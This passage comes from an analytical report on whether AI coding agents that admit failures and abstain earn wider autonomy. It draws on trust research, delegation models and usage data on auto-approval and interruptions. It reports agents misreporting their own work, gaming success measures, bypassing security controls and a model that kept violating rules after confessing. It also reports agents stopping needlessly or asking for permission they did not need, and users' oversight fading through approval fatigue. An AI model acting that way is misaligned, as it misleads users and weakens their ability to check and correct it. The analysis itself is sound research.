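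The argument against honest agents depends on this pattern, in which information about a system's weakness led people to rely on it more than they should have. But explaining why an aid might err is different from admitting that it got a particular slide wrong. The aid also only gave advice, and the students made the final judgement. The studies therefore support a link between explaining why an aid might err and people's reliance on it, but they don't show whether the students would have let the aid work alone.

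Older research on faults has similar findings. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged operators' trust more than a large but constant error. When a fault persisted, trust kept falling until operators understood it and learned to work around it. People also relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Failure reports could have a similar effect by teaching users an agent's weaknesses, but Rabanser and colleagues measured low consistency, which suggests that many failures follow no pattern a user could learn.

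Hospitals offer a closer parallel, because senior doctors regularly decide how much a trainee may do alone. Kennedy and colleagues (2008), in *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work*, observed 88 members of teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine for a total of 216 hours and held brief interviews with 65 participants. They then conducted 36 longer interviews built around video scenes. Supervisors considered four qualities when they judged whether they could trust a trainee to work independently:

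- knowledge and skill
- discernment of limitations
- truthfulness
- conscientiousness

Two of the four qualities, discernment of limitations and truthfulness, belong to what this argument calls oversight-friendly reliability. Discernment of limitations resembles abstention and calibration, and truthfulness resembles honest failure reporting. The decision at stake, which medical educators call "entrustment", was also close to the one in premise 2. *How supervisor trust affects early residents' learning and patient care* defines entrustment as a supervisor's decision to transfer responsibility for a task to a trainee.

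Kennedy and colleagues used observation and interviews to identify the qualities supervisors consider, but did not estimate how much each one counts. A trainee who admits a serious mistake gives evidence of both truthfulness and limited skill, and we cannot predict from the four qualities alone which the supervisor will weigh more heavily. The supervisors also treated a trainee's language as evidence of trustworthiness. Language may be weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, which can produce careful, candid-sounding sentences whether or not they are true. An agent could also exploit a reputation for honesty.

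Complaints from people who use agents show that false reports matter to them. Mittal and colleagues extracted 6,623 failures from their collection of Reddit posts, and in 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions. One agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had left one unchanged. Another user complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, that "Confidently wrong is worse than no answer at all." Reddit users choose what to post, and the researchers warn that these counts do not measure how common each failure is.

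An agent that admits a failure may still lose trust, just less than one whose user catches it hiding the failure. Users also complained about agents that stopped before the work was done (4.5% of the failures) or asked for permission when they should have carried on (1.2%). An agent that abstains too readily could attract the same complaints.

### Evidence that admissions cost trust

Expressing doubt can lower trust immediately. In a preregistered experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions with or without responses from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the system expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants had less confidence in it and agreed with its answers less often. Their own answers became more accurate, which suggests they withheld agreement mostly when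 the system was wrong.

The loss of trust reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* was therefore useful, but it is still evidence against premise 1. Participants became less confident in the system and less likely to accept its answers. If the same thing happens with agents, a programmer who reads many expressions of doubt may give the agent less freedom, and the adoption effect would then favor safety.

Small changes of wording have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

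| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase may have received only about 25 judgements. The difference between 52% and 68% could then be due to chance, but the difference between 4% and 92% is far too large to be. People also relied fairly often on answers that used "I would answer it's", which expresses little doubt or confidence. An agent that expresses doubt about a few answers may therefore lose people's reliance on those answers but keep most of it on the others.

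Seeing a system make mistakes can also lead people to abandon it, a reaction often called algorithm aversion. Lee and See link this reaction to expectations, because people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when it makes mistakes. They also report that people tend to base their trust on a system's worst behavior. A system that is unreliable at first earns less trust and reliance even after it improves.

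These findings make the timing of admissions important. If the coding agent reports four failures in its first week, the programmer may uninstall it before she learns that its reports are accurate. Lee and See describe a loop in which people do not use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust cannot grow. The comparison with medical trainees may also be too favorable to agents. In research that Lee and See review, people were more likely to abandon automated aids than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids.

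Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, asked whether a less reliable agent could give people a more accurate idea of what it can do. In two studies of recommendation systems (526 and 529 participants), features that designers often use to raise trust, such as explanations and user controls, could lead to excessive trust. Lowering recommendation quality reduced the problem. In another study, 119 people made decisions with robots, and lower reliability helped them adjust their trust because they could recognize several errors.

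Rodriguez varied how good the agents were, so these studies concern visible failure, not honesty about failure. Together with the soldier experiments, though, they suggest that the news that a task failed lowers trust and an explanation of the failure raises it, sometimes too far. If the agent writes only "I could not fix the login bug", the programmer may trust it less. If it adds that the test server was down, she may blame the server and trust the agent as much as before, even if the server wasn't the cause.

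### Trust in one answer and trust in the agent

Distinguishing trust in one answer from trust in the agent over time reconciles much of this evidence. When the agent says it is unsure about a bug fix, the programmer should trust that fix less. If she checks many such fixes and finds the doubts justified, she has reason to trust the agent's other statements more, including its statement that a fix works. Kim and colleagues and *Relying on the Unreliable* mostly measured how people respond to individual answers, while Kennedy and colleagues studied how supervisors judge a person.

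Researchers have measured only part of this account. Experiments show that people rely less on an answer when it comes with stated doubt, and that an explanation can restore their trust in an aid after they have seen it err. Researchers have also measured how trust changes after a fault. Lee and See describe a mathematical model in which a fault affects trust most when it happens and less as time passes. In the research they review, an analysis of this kind explained 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on an automated system. The claim that a record of honest reports slowly builds trust is an inference from the interviews with doctors and the idea of process trust.

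A direct test would give people two agents that fail equally often, have only one of them admit its failures, and follow the users' trust and permission settings for several weeks. There seem to be no such experiments on AI agents, even among studies from 2026. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students rated their trust after each of five tasks, but the sessions lasted about 45 minutes, too short for an agent to build a reputation. Mittal and colleagues found that experienced users' willingness to delegate again varied with the type of failure. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and the researchers did not compare an admitted failure with the same failure concealed.

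It is also uncertain how far a reputation for honesty would carry over from one task to another. Lee and See review experiments with simulated plants in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* rated their trust in the agent to email a professor at an average of only 3.10 out of 5, and their wish for it to ask first at 4.65. Their trust did not fall in the same way for checking an assignment before submission, which had higher stakes but a result they could verify.

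A reputation for honesty might spread more widely than these judgements did if people see honesty as part of the agent's character. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* summarizes a theory that supports this. According to the theory, the more a system appears to think, plan and act for itself, the more people's trust is about the system rather than its designer. An agent that writes "I misread the schema, and I should have asked" may well give that impression.

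The theory also predicts that a failure by such a system will feel more like a betrayal. A programmer who finds one concealed failure after months of frank reports might therefore lose more trust than if the agent had never seemed frank. Lee and See's review offers some support from relationships between people, in which managers do particular damage to trust when their actions contradict their stated intentions. Whether users react this way to agents still needs to be tested.

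### Two agents after 50 tasks

Suppose the programmer gives two coding agents 50 tasks each, and each gets 40 right and 10 wrong. The frank agent reports nine of its ten failures and raises no false alarms. The silent agent marks all 50 tasks as done. Her conclusions about the agents depend on how much of their work she checks.

| | Frank agent | Silent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures she knows of if she checks nothing | 9 | 0 |
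| Success rate according to the agent's reports | 82% | 100% |
| Success rate if she checks everything | 80% | 80% |
| "Done" statements that are true | 40 of 41 (98%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

If a user checks nothing and believes what she reads, an agent that stays silent about its failures looks better than one that reports them, and premise 1 fails. Honest reports can earn her trust only if she has some other way of learning about failures, such as a test, a customer's complaint or her own inspection. People often take silence to mean success, though a suspicious user might doubt a perfect record even without such evidence.

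If she checks everything, she learns that the agents are about equally competent, though her estimate of each agent's success rate is still rough (the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 89%). She can expect the frank agent's next "done" to have about a 98% chance of being true, compared with 80% for the silent agent. But before starting a task, both agents have the same 80% chance of success. The evidence therefore justifies more trust in work the frank agent reports as done, but it gives her no reason to prefer that agent for an action she cannot undo, such as deleting old customer accounts.

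Even after checking all 50 tasks, she knows little about the frank agent's miss rate. She has seen only ten failures, one of which the agent didn't report, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 40%. To be 95% confident that an agent's miss rate was below 10%, she would need to see at least 29 failures, all of them reported. A more competent agent takes longer to prove honest because it fails less often. She would need to check about 145 tasks if the agent fails on a fifth of them, and about 580 if it fails on one in twenty.

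In practice, she would probably read the frank agent's nine failure reports and check a few of the 41 tasks it marked as done. If she checks 10 of them at random, she has a 24% chance of finding the one unreported failure. If she checks 10 of the silent agent's tasks, she has a 92% chance of finding at least one. Light checking is usually enough to expose the silent agent and make the frank one look better, consistent with premise 1. But there is a 76% chance that she sees nine honest admissions and no concealed failure, and she might then conclude that the frank agent always reports its failures, when it left one in ten unreported.

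## Why it is rational to delegate more to an agent that knows its limits

Premise 2, that greater trust widens an agent's autonomy, applies even to users who judge the agent correctly, because they have good reason to delegate more once it can tell them which tasks it will probably get right. The premise would be less worrying if it applied only to careless users, such as a programmer who reads nine honest admissions and assumes there is nothing else to find, because careless users can learn to be careful.

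### The delegation threshold

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who decides for each task whether to do the work herself or delegate it to an AI agent. The paper studies agents that misstate their confidence to win work, but its model of the user also applies to honest agents. The user is rational, meaning she draws correct conclusions from what she sees and picks the option with the higher expected payoff.

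A completed task is worth r to her. Doing it herself costs e in time and effort and always succeeds, so her payoff is r − e. Delegating costs a smaller amount, c. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating brings her pr − c on average. She should therefore delegate when

pr − c > r − e

which rearranges to

p > 1 − (e − c)/r

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold. It falls when delegating saves her more effort and rises when the task is worth more.

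Suppose a bug fix is worth $100 to a programmer and costs her $30 to do herself or $10 to delegate. Delegating saves her $20, so the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − 20/100, or 0.80, for delegating to match doing the fix herself. If an agent succeeds on 70% of fixes and doesn't report how confident it is in each one, she delegates none of them, because she would net an average of $60 from each fix she delegated and $70 from each one she did herself.

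Now suppose the agent can tell which fixes are likely to succeed. It marks 60% of them as likely successes, of which 95% succeed, and 40% as doubtful, of which 32.5% succeed. The agent is no more competent than before, since its overall success rate is still 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.325 = 0.70. But the programmer now delegates the likely successes, which bring her 85 each, and does the doubtful ones herself, which bring her 70 each. Her average payoff rises from 70 to 79. AI failures also rise, from 0 to 3 per 100 tasks, because the agent now does 60 fixes instead of none.

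She expects those three failures and loses 300 to them, but she saves 1,200 by delegating 60 fixes, so the failures don't mean that she trusts the agent too much.

The gain comes from the agent's ability to tell which fixes are likely to succeed. An agent that stated 70% confidence in every fix, and was right 70% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated but still get no work, because 70% is below the programmer's threshold. She also doesn't have to take stated confidence at face value. If the agent claimed 95% for a group of fixes of which only 75% succeeded, she would lose 5 per fix by believing it. In Arghal and colleagues' model, the user compares the threshold with the success rate she infers from a report, so with enough past results she can correct for overconfidence. This correction doesn't help if the agent is as confident in its failures as in its successes.

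Getting those past results can be difficult, because the user in the model learns how well the agent does only by delegating. The programmer could run a trial by delegating a mix of 50 fixes of both kinds. Compared with doing them herself, she would lose 10 per fix, or 500 in total. At a gain of 9 per task, she would recover that after another 56 tasks. However, the trial would include only about 30 likely successes, so it would give her only a rough estimate of how often they succeed.

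Failure reports also widen delegation. The calculation so far treats a failed fix as a complete loss, but if the agent reports the failure, the programmer can still do the fix herself and gain r − e. If m is the agent's miss rate, the threshold becomes:

p > (c + m(r − e)) / (e + m(r − e))

An agent that reports none of its failures (m = 1) still needs a success rate of 0.80. For one that reports nine in ten (m = 0.1), the threshold drops to about 0.46, so the programmer delegates every fix to an agent that succeeds on 70% of them, even if it doesn't state its confidence beforehand. Out of 100 fixes, it fails on 30 and leaves three unreported. The programmer's average payoff is 78.9, almost the same as with the agent that sorts its tasks. This assumes that the failures do no damage before she reads the reports.

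Some failures cause damage. If each one does extra damage L, delegating to an agent that reports nothing after the fact is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds 1 − (e − c)/(r + L), which is 0.96 when L is 400. If the programmer bears the damage, she does every fix herself, because even the likely successes have only a 95% chance of working. If her employer's customers bear it and she ignores their losses, she still delegates 60 fixes in every 100. She gains 9 per task on average, while the customers lose 12. Her choice is rational for her but harmful overall, as in the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe for AI companies.

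If the programmer gets only 90% of fixes right, the original threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70. She would fail at ten of every 100 tasks if she did them all herself. If she delegates the 60 likely successes, the agent fails at three and she fails at four of the other 40, so AI failures can rise while total failures fall to seven.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a similar division of labor in a fact-checking experiment. Members of the US public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates by grouping statements with similar estimates and replacing each estimate with the share of statements in its group that were true.

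If the AI's calibrated estimate that a statement is true is x and it decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. It is therefore right 90% of the time about statements it rates at 0.9 or 0.1. The researchers measured V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the estimate x. To get the most statements right, the AI should decide wherever its accuracy is higher than V(x), and people should decide the rest.

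In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw the AI's estimate, could search the web, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have scored alone. But whether people did better than the AI depended on how confident it was. When the AI's estimate was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than a coin toss. When the estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by copying the AI.

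The best policy was therefore to send statements in the range from 0.33 to 0.69 to people and automate the rest. The researchers tested this policy in a second stage with new participants. They calculated the figure for the AI alone, since an AI-only policy needs no participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
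| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable. The AI's estimate was mainly useful for deciding which statements to give to people and helped them little with the statements they received.

People lost accuracy on the confident cases mostly because they gave their own information too much weight. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a fully rational person who sees the AI's estimate can always match its accuracy by copying it when she has no better information. If people were fully rational and accuracy were the only goal, the best policy would be to automate nothing.

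This seems to contradict the claim that premise 2 doesn't depend on human error, but the two calculations treat people's time differently. The experiment's measure of success doesn't count time, whereas the delegation threshold depends on how much effort a rational user saves by delegating. If delegating saved the programmer no effort, e would equal c, the threshold would be 1, and she would delegate nothing that might fail. In the experiment, the best policy also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, but the accuracy figures don't include that saving.

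In a 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers estimate how the best policy would change with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With web access, the model classified 86.4% of statements correctly on its own. The researchers predict that the share of statements sent to people would fall from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9%, and the benefit of involving people from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The estimate assumes that people respond to the AI's assessments as they did in 2024. It also can't separate the effect of self-knowledge from that of competence, because the newer model is both more accurate and less often uncertain.

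Fact-checking is a favorable case for this policy because every error in the experiment counted the same, and a wrong label could not delete anyone's records. For an agent that takes actions, the programmer would need a different threshold for each kind of damage.

### Formal and real authority

Even when the programmer keeps the right to approve an agent's decisions, she can lose control of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who must sign off on every project has formal authority. But if her subordinate knows much more about the projects and his aims are not too far from hers, her best choice is to approve whatever he proposes, which gives him real authority.

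In their model, the manager investigates the possible projects and finds out what each is worth with probability E. The subordinate does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her favorite project, which is worth B to her. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favorite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how similar their aims are. She increases her investigation until a little more would cost as much as it gains her:

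(1 − αe)B = marginal cost of investigating

The left-hand side is the benefit of being informed herself. It shrinks when the subordinate is better informed and when his aims are closer to hers, so in both cases she investigates less. Suppose B is 100, the marginal cost is 100 × E, and α is 0.8. If the subordinate is informed half the time, she investigates enough to be informed 60% of the time. If he is informed 90% of the time, that figure drops to 28%. (This treats e as fixed, although in the full model the subordinate also works harder when she interferes less.)

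The programmer is in the manager's position when the agent asks her to approve a command. As the agent proves better informed, she has reason to read its commands less closely, even if she never changes a setting. This is a sensible use of her time, although it looks the same as the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, which is a lapse of attention. Permission settings record only formal authority, so they can understate how much autonomy an agent has in practice.

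Aghion and Tirole find that real authority also shifts to subordinates when a manager has too many of them to supervise or has to decide quickly. A programmer who runs ten agents at once is in a similar position. They also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the manager reviews the result later. She overrules him only if leaving his decision in place would be worse than reversing it. A programmer who reviews overnight work in the morning is delegating in this way, and the harder the work is to undo, the more of it she will let stand.

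The comparison with employees has limits. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, managers give up formal authority partly to encourage subordinates to gather information and partly to make the job attractive, and neither reason obviously applies to software. The theory's result about investigation is more relevant because it depends only on what the manager gains by checking.

### Similar aims or self-knowledge

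Because the manager's decision depends on α, she checks less when she believes that her subordinate shares her aims. Aghion and Tirole also conclude that managers are more likely to hand over formal authority for decisions on which they can trust the subordinate. The ally principle in political science similarly holds that a rational boss delegates to people whose goals are close to her own. It is a common result in models of how legislatures delegate to government agencies, at least when an agency can predict the effects of its policies.

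An agent can report honestly without sharing its user's aims, so honest reports don't by themselves justify the great deal of freedom that the ally principle would give an agent that shared them, including over choices the user could not specify in advance. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who has learned nothing "prefers to confess ignorance" and recommends doing nothing, because some of the projects would be very bad for him. He would do this even if he cared nothing for the manager's interests, so his confession shows only that he doesn't know which project is best.

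Confessing ignorance still greatly affects what she lets him do. Suppose α is 0.8, B is 100, he is informed 70% of the time, and a project chosen at random would cost her 200 on average. If he guessed whenever he was uninformed, his proposals would be worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 200, or −4, on average, and a manager with no information of her own would reject them all. If he has the same aims but confesses ignorance instead of guessing, every proposal he makes is worth 80, and she approves them all.

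An honest report is evidence of similar aims only if an agent with different aims would have been less likely to make it. Suppose the programmer thinks there is a 50% chance that her agent shares her aims, and that an agent that shares them reports 90% of its failures. If an agent with other aims would also report 90%, even 20 honest reports should leave her as unsure as before. If that agent would report only 60%, each report multiplies the odds that her agent shares her aims by 1.5, and five reports raise her confidence to 88%. This calculation treats each report as separate evidence, but five reports of failed tests may all come from one trained habit, in which case they are little more evidence than one report would be.

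An agent can be honest without having good aims. In OpenAI's experiment with a weak grader, the model confessed to its violations but kept committing them. That result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

For many tasks, the programmer only needs the agent to know its limits. If she has checked that 95% of the fixes it marks as likely to succeed actually work, she can delegate such fixes without forming a view of its aims. She also needs its aims to be similar to hers when she gives it discretion, for example over which bugs matter or whether to tell customers about a fault, because she has no success rate for those choices. But similar aims alone are not enough, since an agent that pursued exactly her goals could still mistake customer records for test data and delete them.

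### When abstention narrows delegation

An agent that abstains also limits delegation, because it hands tasks back. If a user already delegates all their work to an agent, learning its limits can only reduce the number of tasks the agent does. This is a serious objection to premise 2, and whether it holds depends on what the user delegated before.

Suppose a more competent agent succeeds on 85% of fixes. This is above the programmer's threshold of 80%, so she delegates everything. The agent then starts to separate the fixes it is likely to get right from the doubtful ones. The likely group makes up 60% of the fixes, and 95% of them succeed. Only 70% of the rest succeed, which is below her threshold, so she takes those back. The table compares this case with two users of the original agent, which succeeds on 70% of fixes. One delegated nothing, and the other overrated the agent and delegated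 everything.

| Starting point | Tasks delegated per 100 | AI failures per 100 tasks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% agent, user delegated nothing | 0 → 60 | 0 → 3 | 70 → 79 |
| 70% agent, user delegated everything | 100 → 60 | 30 → 3 | 60 → 79 |
| 85% agent, user delegated everything | 100 → 60 | 15 → 3 | 75 → 79 |

All three users end up delegating the same tasks, but only the user who had delegated nothing has widened the agent's autonomy. A rational user who previously knew only the average success rate will delegate more if that average was below the threshold and some group of tasks turns out to be above it, and less if the average was above the threshold and some group turns out to be below it. Otherwise, delegation doesn't change. A user who overrated the agent gains the most from its abstention.

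The narrowing may be temporary, because a user who has taken some tasks back may also offer the agent new ones. Suppose the programmer with the 85% agent also has 100 database jobs that she used to do herself because the agent would get only 70% of them right. If it can sort those as well as the original agent sorted bug fixes, she delegates 60 of them. The agent now does 120 tasks instead of 100 and fails on 6 instead of 15. At this 5% failure rate, she would have to delegate 300 tasks before failures returned to 15. Wider autonomy can therefore come with fewer failures, but not necessarily less harm, because a failed database job may do more damage than a failed bug fix.

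The number of delegated tasks also doesn't show changes in how often the user checks them. Suppose a check costs the programmer 5 and always reveals a failure in time for her to redo the fix, which saves her 70. With the 85% agent and no confidence reports, a check saves her 10.5 on average, so she checks all 100 fixes. Once the agent separates likely successes from doubtful fixes, checking a likely success saves her only 3.5 on average, less than the check costs, while checking a doubtful fix saves her 21. She therefore checks only the 40 doubtful fixes and misses three failures she would have caught before.

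She also keeps delegating the doubtful fixes, because delegating and checking one brings her 76 on average, compared with 70 for doing it herself. She would therefore rather have the agent attempt a doubtful fix and flag it for review than decline it. The agent still does all 100 fixes, but 60 now take effect without review.

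## How autonomy has widened in the use of AI agents

The delegation threshold describes what a rational user would do with an agent that knows its limits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a large source of evidence on what users actually do. It draws on millions of interactions, some in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the rest through its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models.

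By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but under full auto-approval it doesn't ask. Anthropic timed each turn, which starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Before | After | Groups or dates compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% | over 40% | Users with under 50 sessions; users with about 750 |
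| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% | Users with about 10 sessions; more experienced users |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes | Late September 2025; early January 2026 |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August 2025; December 2025 |

Autonomy widened unevenly. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and almost all turns outside the longest 1% kept roughly the same length, so long unsupervised runs remained rare. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The change in approvals affects far more of the work, since experienced users auto-approve an additional fifth of their sessions.

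### Why experienced users approve fewer actions

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign of growing trust, and the title of a short press summary by Digital Watch, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, gives the same explanation. But the study measured users' behavior, not their trust in the agent, and several other explanations fit the same figures.

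Use of auto-approval may rise for reasons other than growing trust. The setting is off by default, so a user who wanted it from the first day but took 60 sessions to find it would look like someone whose trust had grown. So would a user who trusts the agent no more than before but is tired of approval prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

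Cautious users may also have quit. Someone who quits after 100 sessions isn't counted in the figure for 750 sessions. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users quit and everyone else stays, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody has changed a setting.

The most experienced users were such heavy users that they may have differed from the typical newcomer from the start. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day.

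Better models could have made auto-approval more attractive. Anthropic argues that model capability cannot be the only cause of the longer runs, because their length grew smoothly and did not jump with each new release. This is reasonable, but the product also improved between releases, and the success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled from August to December. The most experienced users tended to have better models, because users reach their 750th session later than their 50th.

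The work was also changing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The average value of a session, estimated from what similar work costs on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27% over that period. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. If more valuable jobs also involve more steps, a user may turn on auto-approval simply because approving each step has become impractical.

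More skilled users also get more work out of each instruction. A novice's prompt set off about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert's. Expertise here means knowledge of the task's subject, not familiarity with Claude Code. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up a five-point scale of expertise came with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more from novice to expert, compared with 140% before the adjustment. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from differences in the work, the users' occupations or the models.

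Trust is probably part of the explanation, because people who had come to distrust the agent would probably keep reading its commands. But these figures don't show how large a part it plays.

It is even less clear whether honest reporting played any part. Anthropic's study shows that autonomy widens with experience, but it does not compare users whose agent admitted its failures with users whose agent concealed them. If an agent fixed 95 bugs in 100, its users might well auto-approve more regardless of how honest its reports were. It would be useful to compare how often people turn on auto-approval after the agent admits a failure with how often they do so after discovering one themselves.

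The study includes one measure of self-limitation, which is how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification. As tasks became more complex, it did so more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the stops that Anthropic sampled, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to ask about a vague request, and 11% to ask for approval before acting. These questions mostly concern what the user wants, so they are not quite abstention. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

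When an agent asks its user questions, the user can redirect it without reading every command. This might lead users to auto-approve more, as premise 2 predicts. To test this, researchers would need to compare the agent with an otherwise similar one that asks less.

### Better supervision or later supervision

Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more during the work. Anthropic argues that they are not necessarily giving up oversight, because effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters."

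However, interruptions could increase even if nobody watched more closely. A user who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Suppose that all users, new and experienced, interrupt 21% of turns under auto-approval and 1% of other turns. They would then interrupt 5% of turns overall if auto-approval covered 20% of turns, and 9% if it covered 40%. The 21% and 1% are invented, but they reproduce the rates in the study without anyone watching more closely.

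Users also often interrupted for reasons other than catching mistakes. In 32% of the sampled interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had already received enough help.

Even a well-judged interruption comes after the agent has started to act, so it may be too late to stop an action that cannot be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its API sample were irreversible, so supervising agents after they start may be good enough for most work. But the sample contained nearly a million actions, so about 8,000 appeared irreversible, though some may have been part of simulations or tests.

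People were also less involved in more complex work done through the API, playing some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks involve more steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both percentages are upper limits because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

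To find out whether supervision has improved, researchers would need to know what share of harmful actions users stop in time, with and without auto-approval. Coding also makes it easier to supervise an agent after it acts, because a user can run the code and see whether it works. In fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it, Anthropic expects that the shift away from approving each action may be slower or take a different form.

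### Freedom for some tasks but not others

The rate of auto-approval does not show which tasks users hand over. A rate of 40% could mean that 40% of experienced users auto-approve everything, or that all of them auto-approve the safest 40% of their sessions.

The second pattern is closer to what the students in *Assistant or Actor?* wanted. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, change files and send messages, and they were most wary of letting it email a professor. On the other four tasks, their trust averaged 3.80 to 3.95 out of 5, and their wish to approve its actions averaged 2.40 to 2.85.

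The email was the second of the five tasks. On the third, a comparison of internship offers, trust averaged 3.95, the highest for any task. The students therefore seem to have trusted the agent less with one kind of action without thinking less of it in general.

All 20 students identified the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. One acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Students also objected to less serious actions. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule they had asked it to plan as a file without telling them.

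The researchers acknowledge that their study cannot show whether trust fell because the email was irreversible or because someone else would see it. Some students may also have trusted the agent less on the email because it wrote a weaker one. They rated its success on that task at 3.70, compared with at least 4.30 on every other task.

The students stated these preferences in a single session with invented documents. Those who want to approve every email may change their minds after a month of approval requests. Separate permissions for each type of action would suit these preferences, but the study did not test whether students would keep such settings.

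### How unreliability limits deployed agents

Companies that deploy agents often keep them under close control. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with the teams behind 20 deployed systems. The survey analysis covers the 86 responses that described systems in production or pilot use. Of the surveyed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. For evaluation, 74% relied on human judgement.

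For comparison, Anthropic found that a prompt in Claude Code led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. These actions may not be equivalent to the steps in the survey.

Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge, and they dealt with it by restricting what the agents could do. In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, the agent followed a workflow that people had set in advance. One agent that investigated technical incidents could read the live system but not change it, and it wrote bug reports for engineers to review. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed environment with rigorous checks.

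If unreliability keeps autonomy narrow, greater reliability should widen it, which supports premise 2. But Pan and colleagues define reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a given time in a given environment. That definition is closer to competence than to honest reporting, so the teams might loosen their limits for an agent that failed less often even if its reports were no more honest.

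Some teams had a language model score the confidence of each response an agent gave, and used the scores to decide how much human review the work needed. They sent low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. Better confidence estimates could let such teams leave more work unreviewed but, as with the outside estimates of Zhang and colleagues, the estimates could improve without the agent becoming more honest.

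People may also keep reviewing agents' work after the unreliability that prompted the review is gone. Pan and colleagues suggest that human review could remain a deliberate design principle. Some results are also hard to verify quickly. When AI agents handle insurance work, for example, mistakes may show up only later, as financial losses or delays in approving patients' care. It may therefore take a long time to show that an agent has improved.

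The survey probably over-represents people in the researchers' professional networks. Only 60 respondents answered the question about steps, and only 31 answered the one about evaluation. The answers date from 2025, and companies may have relaxed their step limits since then as models improved.

### When people take autonomy back

People also reduce an agent's autonomy after it fails. The experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed were less willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed security controls than after the other failures. Their average willingness was 2.14 out of 5, about 0.9 points lower.

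In the longer term, the users tended to propose tighter permissions after an agent had overstepped its authority, and to check its output by hand after it had misrepresented its work or gamed a measure of success. This is some of the most direct evidence that an agent's reporting affects its autonomy, because closer checking narrows that autonomy even if the agent's permissions stay the same. However, the evidence concerns false reports, so the effect of honest ones remains an inference.

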